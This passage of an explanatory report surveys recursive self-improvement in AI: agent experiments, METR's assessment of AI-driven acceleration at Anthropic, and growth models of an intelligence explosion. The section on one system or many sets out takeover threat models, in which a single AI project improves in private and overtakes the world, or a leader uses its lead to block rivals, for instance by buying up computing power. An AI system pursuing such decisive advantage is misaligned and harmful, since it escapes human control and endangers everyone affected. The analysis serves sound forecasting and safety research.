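for every updated improver *Φ_k*. Here *S* is a starting system together with its experience, and *J* is its success on tasks that call for new skills or new combinations of skills. Both improvers must have the same budget, and an evaluator outside their control must measure *J*. The improver must also have produced the change to itself, using evidence from a physics simulator or the real world. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) sets a similar standard, requiring larger gains from shared starting points under matched limits.

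Yang and Xu tested an agent that controlled a simulated robot arm. The agent could change only the rules and facts in its instructions. A *method text* described how it should learn from failures, and a second process could rewrite that text. In the first attempt, the rewritten methods filled up with advice about operating this particular robot, such as how high to hover, rather than advice about how to improve. None of the rewrites beat the original.

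The researchers then banned any mention of the robot's parts, tools or movements. One rewrite now passed 112 of 144 trials, compared with 83 for the original, and the system adopted it. The rewrite's instructions to the agent were to group failures by cause, fix the most common cause first and say which failure each new rule would prevent. But the original method had passed 117 trials in the first attempt with almost the same wording, so its later score of 83 may have been bad luck.

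To find out, Yang and Xu ran each method three more times from the same starting instructions, which passed 42 of 99 trials on unfamiliar tasks. The table shows how many trials the resulting instructions passed:

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Total out of 297 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42 | 82 | 42 | 166 |
| Rewritten | 79 | 84 | 66 | 229 |

The best runs were almost equal. The rewritten method seems more reliable, since it produced an improvement in all three runs, while the original did so in only one. But there are 20 ways to divide six scores into two groups of three, and three of them favour one group at least this strongly. If the methods were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance 15% of the time. On a second set of unfamiliar tasks, that probability was 10%.

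The rewritten method also failed a safety condition that Yang and Xu had set in advance, so they could not claim to have met the full standard. One of its sets of instructions led the arm to touch the table in two trials, while the original method's instructions never did. The contact came from a part of the gripper that sits 12 millimetres below the point whose position the agent's tools report. Two accidents don't show that the rewritten method is more dangerous, especially as its agents completed more tasks and so had more chances to touch the table.

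### One better improver and a series of them

These experiments provide some evidence that an AI system can improve the procedure it uses to make improvements. MetaRSI-v1's second term is the clearest evidence, and the transfer of hyperagents to mathematics grading also supports this conclusion. AIDE² and the robot agent leave the question open in their settings.

A stronger claim is that the gains themselves grow. Showing this would require a series of comparisons, each from a common starting system, in which, say, the second improver beat the first by two points, the third beat the second by three, and so on. Chen, Zhu and Zheng add that anyone making this claim should state how many rounds it covers and count the total cost. None of these experiments included such a series. MetaRSI-v1 was the only one that followed a changing improver for several rounds and reported the gain in each, and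 its gains fell. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

An older experiment comes closer, though in a narrow setting. In 2021, Metz and colleagues trained neural networks to act as training algorithms, adjusting the parameters of other networks. The networks started with random settings and trained one another, and as they got better at it, their own training sped up. They had much room to improve because they began with almost no ability. A coding agent built on a modern language model starts much further along, so its next gain may be harder to find.

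## How far AI now does the research that produces AI

MetaRSI-v1 and AIDE² made their improvements within limits researchers set in advance. An AI laboratory can also count as an improver, on a much larger scale. In the update rule, *X* would be the laboratory's latest model, and *I* would be everything that produces the next one, including the staff, their computers and the models they already use. Each new model becomes part of *I*, so the improver changes with every generation. How much the improver gains depends on which parts of the work the models can do.

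### One development cycle

The first step in a research cycle is choosing a question, and people still do most of this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's staff set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

Models are getting better at smaller choices, such as what to try next when a training run keeps crashing. Anthropic picked 129 moments from early 2026 at which one of its researchers had made a poor choice. It showed its models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, won 64%. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the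 time. A model that took over all these decisions would probably correct some mistakes and introduce many others.

Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges into its shared codebase rose from a few per cent before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. Claude also reviews each proposed change before it is merged. When Anthropic tested this automated review on past changes, it found that the review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot site. People also review the code, but they can't read it as fast as Claude writes it, so their reviews have become a bottleneck.

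AI has gone furthest in running experiments when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without failing any correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so these results are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how much faster real training would run.

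OpenAI describes a similar division of work. In September 2026 the company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Judging results is harder to hand over to AI, although Claude has done it in one project where people had defined success. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each method on a scale from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. A team of Claude agents, which proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. However, the result didn't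 transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents also had a score that measured their progress, which many research projects lack.

People still do the most important parts of training the main models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied this work at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to this work without human help. Anthropic's researchers did describe "signs of life", which suggested that this could change soon. AI agents already help to keep training running. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting in about two hours, which would normally take a person two or three days.

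The last step is release. At OpenAI, people decide whether to scale up a system, pause work on it or deploy it.

### From more code to more research

In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. Passing tests doesn't guarantee quality either. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests. Anthropic's figure leaves out changes that reviewers rejected, but merged code can still be long-winded or unimportant.

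People also choose different work when code takes less effort to produce. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened without AI, so the fixes were probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

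Still, eight times as much code is evidence of some gain in research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions it implies that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. A simple model shows how an eightfold increase might become a twofold one. Suppose research output depends on code, *C*, and on everything else a researcher does, *R*:

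$$\text{output} = C^{1/3} \times R^{2/3}$$

If *C* rises eightfold and *R* stays the same, output doubles, because the cube root of eight is two. The exponents are only illustrative. Kwa's argument also assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If only half of it were useful, *C* would rise fourfold and output by a factor of about 1.6. Kwa says others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

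Staff's own estimates are higher. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research was more doubtful, and in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* it asked exactly what the question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

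People can work much faster with AI without producing much more of value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, when the project hardly needed one. METR tried to measure speed and value separately in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question.

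Even the lower figures may be too high. In an earlier METR experiment, developers overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. METR also examined seven people in the new survey who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the finished work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported the smallest gains of any group. The sample was also far from random, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

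A controlled trial can compare tasks done with and without AI, rather than rely on people's impressions. But METR (2026) found in February that its latest trial was probably missing the most active users of AI. Developers who expected a large benefit from AI were less likely to take part because they would have to do some tasks without it, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants had started choosing tasks that suited AI agents. Such trials therefore become less reliable as AI becomes more useful.

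Weak survey evidence can also make AI look safer than it is. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 cited a staff survey as evidence that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In May, METR criticised the survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

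### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most public evidence about AI's role in AI research comes from the companies doing that research. In October 2026, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described one attempt to give outsiders a better view. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November, after its staff had seen a large amount of Anthropic's internal data.

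METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. It interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. It didn't test the unreleased models itself, so its results depend on Anthropic's records being accurate.

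METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the speedup was due to AI. It measured the rate of improvement with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, progress on this measure is 1.9 times as fast.

| Estimate | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
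|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same measure under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The overall judgement compares the present with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

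The result depends on which date is used for each model. A laboratory may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR could use the date on which each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and that its rate did not otherwise change. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible.

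The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 is harder to interpret. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Anthropic's models are also approaching the top score on more and more of its benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

METR's estimate covers *well-specified tasks*, which a program or a language model can grade automatically. Models may be improving more slowly at messier work, where success is harder to define. This is a serious limitation because such work includes choosing a research direction. A laboratory could double its rate of progress on gradable tasks while its models became only slightly better at deciding what to study.

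METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the research. The rate rose from 1 to 1.9, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is about 0.7. On this simple reading, the rate would have risen to about 1.2 without AI.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, and it calls the 80% figure very uncertain. The evidence that progress has sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much AI contributed.

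Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. The removed material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which would have helped readers judge the 80% figure. METR kept control of its conclusions and acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. Bot Mutiny also reports that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work, and that Anthropic dropped a planned check partway through. The check would have covered how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

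There is some reason to trust METR's judgement anyway. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find much acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's figures were also close to METR's. In a public document in August, Anthropic had said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the document, where it put its central estimate just below two and said it might plausibly have passed that level. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

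Such a small difference matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, went further after reading the November assessment, concluding that Anthropic had already passed the level its policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

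### What people still supply

In the project on supervising stronger models, staff controlled the aims and the tests by supplying the problem and the scoring guide. Claude agents did nearly all the other work, so Claude controlled much of the method within that one project.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI. The company distinguishes research on which AI collaborates from research that AI leads. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that AI moves from collaborating to leading when it makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. Who makes those decisions is a better measure of control than how much code AI writes, since Claude could write every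 line without leading any research if people chose every project.

People still choose which problems to work on, and that may be the most important part of research. Anthropic replies that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that kind of work. Even if it never learned to choose good problems, each researcher could direct far more work than before.

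This is a reasonable argument for faster progress, but it doesn't show that models could do the research without human researchers. Anthropic says its staff now have many more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue. Choosing well among them matters more now because a poor choice can set a large team of agents working on the wrong problem.

Claude's judgement is also improving. Its success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude graded the sessions, so some of the rise could reflect bias in its grading. Engineers had also already decided that most of these problems were worth solving.

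Forecasts of when models will take over the remaining work depend on whether judgement keeps improving in this way. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the trend in Anthropic's internal data and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Todd's extrapolation assumes that the last parts of the job will be about as easy to automate as the earlier ones. The length of software tasks that models can complete rose from about four minutes of human work in March 2024 to twelve hours two years later, which supports an optimistic view. But that measure covers only tasks that someone has already set.

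### Where rules would draw the line

Proposed rules would apply at different points in this handover. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. This would apply even while people directed all the research, but regulators would have to define "much stronger". Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, has called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, which would have to specify how much human involvement exempts a laboratory. A broad ban might already cover companies whose models write most of their code, while a narrow one might apply only once a model could build its successor alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has instead suggested capability limits, each of which laboratories would agree not to pass until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. His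 main yardstick is *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but points out that this one takes no account of reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A model could therefore become a much better AI researcher without getting any closer to the limit.

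## Whether each improvement makes the next one faster

AI can speed up AI research without causing an intelligence explosion. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That is consistent with progress continuing at the new pace, but also with each improvement speeding up the next, so that the pace keeps doubling.

Yudkowsky compares the second possibility to a nuclear chain reaction. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction grows if each split causes more than one further split on average, and dies out if it causes fewer. In the first nuclear reactor, in 1942, the average reached 1.0006, enough to double the reaction rate every two minutes. Self-improving AI would have a similar threshold, but researchers can only estimate whether they are above or below it.

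### Three arguments for an explosion

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's argument into three steps:

1. People will build AI with human-level intelligence.
2. Soon afterwards there will be *AI+*, which is more intelligent than any person, because people can extend the methods that produced the first AI.
3. Soon after that there will be *AI++*, which is vastly more intelligent, because AI+ will be better than people at designing AI.

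"Soon" here means within decades, and each step assumes that no disaster, deliberate decision to stop, or other obstacle prevents it. The third step relies on the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers accepted might be false, for example if greater intelligence did not make a system a better designer.

*The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) explains that the argument works without a single scale of intelligence, as long as machines have some self-amplifying capacity that goes along with other capacities people care about. Skill at software research might be one such capacity. The argument also leaves the pace open, because Chalmers used "singularity" for any explosion of the kind Good described, whether or not it accelerated.

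The philosopher Nick Bostrom addressed the pace in *Superintelligence* (2014) with a simple ratio:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

The left side is how fast a system's intelligence, *I*, is rising. *O* is *optimisation power*, the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and *R* is *recalcitrance*, or how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the system does nearly all the work on itself, so that *O* doubles whenever *I* does. If recalcitrance stays the same, every doubling of intelligence takes as long as the last. If recalcitrance halves with each doubling of intelligence, the next doubling takes half as long, and if it doubles, the next takes twice as long.

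Bostrom thought recalcitrance might fall quickly. He took the history of hardware and software to suggest that AI systems had been doubling in power every 18 months. If human effort stayed roughly constant over that time, then with each doubling the same effort produced twice the gain per year, so recalcitrance must have halved.

Yudkowsky argues that history understates how much an AI could gain by using each increase in its intelligence to find the next. Scientists have had to work harder for each new discovery, but their brains have stayed the same. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) also appeals to human evolution. Our brains are more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and natural selection kept enlarging them over millions of years although they use a lot of energy. This suggests that extra intelligence kept helping our ancestors survive and reproduce by enough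 to outweigh the energy it used. However, our ancestors did not use their larger brains to design still larger ones, so the example is only indirect evidence about an AI that redesigns itself.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a toy model that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, the researchers are AIs running on the computers they are improving. If the first doubling of computer speed takes them two years, the second takes one, because they now think twice as fast, and the third takes six months. After four years, their speed would be infinite. The model assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thought, which critics of the intelligence explosion deny.

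### The growth equation

Economists allow for ideas becoming harder to find. In 1995 Charles Jones published a model of innovation that researchers now apply to AI:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

For AI, *A* is usually the efficiency of the software, meaning how little computation is needed to train a model to a given level. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives one measure by which *A* rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. In 2026, training a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took 1/700 of the computation it had taken in 2019.

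*L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* is a constant for their productivity. The exponent *λ* measures the gain from adding researchers. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. The exponent *β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers and a positive *β*, percentage growth slows as *A* rises.

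Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, *C*. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *CA*. Putting this into the equation and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Only *A* changes on the right side. If *λ* is greater than *β*, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If *β* is greater, the growth rate falls, even though AI does all the research and every improvement provides more researchers.

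If *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5, doubling efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers, which by itself would make progress 52% faster, since 2 to the power 0.6 is 1.52. But ideas also become harder to find, which by itself would make progress 29% slower. Together, these effects make progress about 7% faster, so the next doubling takes about 7% less time. With *β* = 0.7, the harder ideas outweigh the extra researchers, and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last.

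The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year:

| *β* (with *λ* = 0.6) | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together | All later doublings included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.2 months | 6.4 months | 7.5 years | 14.9 years |
| 0.6 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | No limit |
| 0.7 | 12.9 months | 22.4 months | 13.9 years | No limit |

In the first row, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so even an endless series of doublings would take only about 15 times as long as the first. Researchers often combine the two exponents into one number, the *return to research*, *λ*/*β*. The threshold is 1, and the return is 1.2 in the first row and 0.86 in the last.

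### Where the model breaks

Taken literally, the first row predicts infinitely efficient software in just under 15 years. A little over a year before that date, after 36 doublings, the software would already be 69 billion times as efficient as at the start, and a training run that once took a hundred days would take about an eighth of a millisecond on the same hardware. Some limit that the equation leaves out, such as the least computation that any training method needs, would constrain progress long before then. The infinity shows that the equation must stop being accurate at some point, although it could still describe many of the earlier doublings well.

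Ord identifies another reason the infinity is unrealistic. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a real system improves in rounds, because each successor has to go through design, training and testing before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time*. If every round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so efficiency can't become infinite by any date.

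Growth could reach infinity in a finite time only if the time each round takes shrank towards zero quickly enough. If successive rounds take a year, six months, three months and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so growth never reaches infinity in a finite time, however much each round adds.

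Growth could still be extremely fast. Ord thinks progress would plausibly go through several phases. As AI took over the research, generation times would fall from human to machine timescales, and the growth rate would rise. Once generation times could fall no further, growth would continue at a high but steady percentage rate, then level off as the system approached some ceiling.

The return to research could also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues show how this might produce a "growth spurt". Suppose a training run spends 50 hours on one process and 50 on another, and AI can speed up only the first. Making that process ten times as fast cuts the run from 100 hours to 55, but even an infinite speed-up couldn't bring it below 50. A researcher who measured the return early in this spurt might expect progress to keep accelerating, even though it would soon stall.

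### Estimates of the return to research

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that an explosion driven by software alone was plausible. Davidson and Houlden then built a more detailed model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). Their central estimate of the return to research was about 1.2, as in the first row of the table, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If *λ* is 0.6, each doubling would take 87% longer than the last at the low end of that range and 26% less time at the high end. They estimated about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

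Both works rely heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, so their agreement adds little evidence. Those estimates also describe human researchers whose hardware was improving. Applying them to AI researchers on fixed hardware assumes the same exponents would hold.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, a method that assumes efficiency grows steadily. By one estimate, training efficiency was tripling every year. Staff and computing power at the leading companies were also roughly tripling, which makes the return about 1. At that return, steady growth requires effort to double each time efficiency doubles.

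They then ask whether AI currently supplies that extra effort, while people still do part of the research. The calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, the scale on which METR measured Anthropic's progress. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For those points to double research effort, each would have to raise it by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make research about 15% more productive.

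The observed figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If Anthropic's staff now produce four times as much with AI, as they reported in the early 2026 survey, the gain is about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. At that rate, doubling the software's efficiency raises research effort by only about half. Progress may be faster than before, but on these figures it is not yet accelerating by itself.

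The 9% figure could be too high or too low, because its inputs are very uncertain. Staff probably overestimated their own gains, and if the true gain was twofold, the figure would be only 4% per point. Engineering is also only part of research, so a gain in engineers' output overstates the gain in research effort. But the 9% is an average over more than a year in which models became much more useful. If output doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent figure would be 19%, which is above the threshold.

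The threshold could also move. Cunningham and colleagues list a 2026 estimate that efficiency across all of training rises tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to roughly 7% per point, below the 9% they observed. But effort may also have grown faster. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. Combining an estimate of efficiency growth from one year with an estimate of effort growth from another could therefore give the wrong answer.

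In a July 2026 note with the same title as the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham call this calibration a "very loose" first draft. They find no overwhelming evidence for any of the obstacles that might make an acceleration fizzle out, and say they can't rule out a rapid and long acceleration. They most want better data from AI companies, since outsiders don't know, for example, how a company divides its research budget between staff and computing power.

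Besides speeding up software research, better AI can speed up research on chips and raise economic output, some of which pays for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these feedback loops. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. The result supports the view that several weak loops can together cross a threshold that none crosses alone. However, it assumes full automation of software research, which AI has not yet reached.

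### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions the hypothesis that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate through recursive self-improvement, causing a sharp break in human history. He argues that such growth is so unusual that anyone who predicts it needs very strong evidence. He gives five reasons for doubt, one of which is that good ideas become harder to find.

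Computer chips are a standard example of improvements getting harder to make. Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If that pattern holds for AI, each improvement would take a self-improving system more effort than the last.

But the same figures also show that progress can accelerate even when ideas get much harder to find. Chip density doubled about twenty times over that period, so each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before. If every doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, as it would if the researchers were AI systems running on the chips, there would have been far more of them than the next doubling required. The return to research in this case is nearly 5. The calculation leaves out the increasingly expensive factories that chips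 require, and software may not follow the same pattern.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that each improvement can require more work than the last while progress still speeds up in calendar time. If the next improvement requires twice as much work, but three times as many researchers share it efficiently, it takes two-thirds as long. The growth equation already includes diminishing returns as *β*, so their existence doesn't settle whether *λ* is larger than *β*.

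Thorstad also argues that machine intelligence has grown much more slowly than computing power, which has grown exponentially for decades. He uses this against Bostrom, as the *Summary* of his paper explains. If each improvement in hardware has added less intelligence than the last, recalcitrance has been rising rather than halving every 18 months.

Whether each improvement makes the next one faster depends on how one measures intelligence. Chess programs have gained rating points at a roughly steady rate, which looks like linear progress. But Ord points out that the rating scale is logarithmic. A 400-point lead gives a player odds of about ten to one of winning, and an 800-point lead gives odds of a hundred to one, so a steady climb in rating is an exponential climb in the odds of winning. Thorstad could correctly reply that nobody has shown that the odds are the better measure. The shape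 of a progress curve is therefore weak evidence for or against an explosion.

Switching between a measure and its logarithm doesn't affect whether growth is infinite, because if one grows without limit, so does the other. Other choices of measure do matter. For example, the average time a system works before making a mistake goes to infinity when its success rate reaches 100%. A chart of that time would show a singularity, even though the system had only become perfectly reliable at one set of tasks.

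Thorstad doesn't claim that diminishing returns make an explosion impossible. He asks for a good argument that other forces will outweigh them, so the growth equation doesn't refute him, though his critics sometimes treat it as if it did. The equation shows which force would have to be stronger for an explosion to happen, and the available estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. An explosion is therefore worth taking seriously, but the evidence doesn't justify confidently expecting one.

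### From acceleration to a fast take-off

Even if progress accelerates, take-off could be slow. In the first row of the table, a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes 7.5 years, compared with 10 years without acceleration. A return of 3.6, at the top of Davidson and Houlden's range, would cut the time to 3.7 years if *λ* is 0.6. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* similarly argues that if feedback across the whole economy is only just strong enough for explosive growth, its effects may take many decades to become dramatic.

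The starting pace matters more than *β* in these examples. If automating the research cut the time for the first doubling from a year to a month, the same ten doublings would take about 7.5 months with *β* at 0.5 and 14 months with *β* at 0.7. Progress would be very fast in both cases, although it would steadily slow down in the second. Ord likewise warns that a single tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human-paced progress into each year, even without further acceleration.

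A fast take-off also requires the gains to be broad. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to begin in tasks with easily checked results, such as programming and parts of mathematics. A system might become extremely good at making its own software efficient while improving much less at work that has no clear test. Its efficiency would rise very quickly, but its other abilities could stay below human level.

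### One system or many

Yudkowsky expected a fast take-off, and he also thought a single AI project might find the right design, improve it in private and overtake the rest of the world before anyone could respond. He and Hanson debated this at length in 2008.

Hanson objected mainly to the idea that a single AI system could take over the world, not to the idea of rapid growth. He noted that the world economy doubled roughly every 900 years in the age of farming and roughly every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution, about 60 times as fast. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to three months. But no single farm or factory took over the world in either of the earlier transitions. The new methods consisted of many separate innovations that spread through copying and trade.

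He expected the same of AI. A capable system would need an enormous amount of detailed knowledge, which many people and companies would produce and sell to one another. A team that made everything itself would fall behind competitors that bought the best available parts. Yudkowsky replied that, unlike a car part, an improvement to one AI's design might be useless in another, and that a team with a decisive improvement would have little reason to sell it.

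Today's industry only partly fits either picture. Several companies compete at the frontier and publish some of their methods, as Hanson would expect. They also keep their most valuable methods secret, which was Anthropic's reason for removing evidence from METR's report.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* extends its model to several research groups and finds that sharing improvements can make progress self-amplifying across the whole field even when it isn't in any single group. Suppose a 10% improvement at either of two laboratories leads to a further 7% there and, through published work, 4% at the other. Either laboratory alone would slow down, since 10% would lead to 7% and then to about 5%. If both improve by 10%, each then gets 7% from its own work and 4% from the other's, which makes 11%, and the gains grow. In that case, a laboratory that stopped sharing to protect its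 lead could end its own acceleration.

If a leader can accelerate alone, a small lead in time could become a large lead in ability. A laboratory six months ahead of its rival is 1.4 times as efficient if efficiency doubles every year, but 8 times as efficient if it doubles every two months. Ord counts this among the dangers of recursive self-improvement because it makes a winner-take-all race more likely. The rival would still reach the leader's current level six months later, unless the leader used its temporary advantage to stop it, for instance by buying up the available computing power. To pull ahead permanently, a system would need both fast growth and a way to keep others from copying its methods or catching up on their own.

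## Compute, experiments and the outside world as limits on speed

Resources are the last of the six conditions. A program can rewrite its own code in minutes, but it can't produce more computer chips that way. The growth equation included hardware only as something for AI researchers to run on, but researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If there aren't enough computers for experiments, adding more AI researchers may achieve very little.

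### Why ideas need experiments

Researchers usually can't tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method will work, so they have to train one model with it and one without it, then compare the two. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a shortage of either researchers or computing power limits how useful the other is, because researchers come up with the experiments worth running and need computing power to run them.

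Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month and its staff have 100 ideas a month. If AI raises the number of ideas to 1,000, 900 go untested, and the laboratory gains only if it can tell which 100 are most promising.

Experiments already take up most of the computing power that laboratories use for research and development. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and 10% for the final training runs of its models.

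### How easily researchers can replace computers

Economists describe how inputs combine with a *production function*. A common one for AI research is

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

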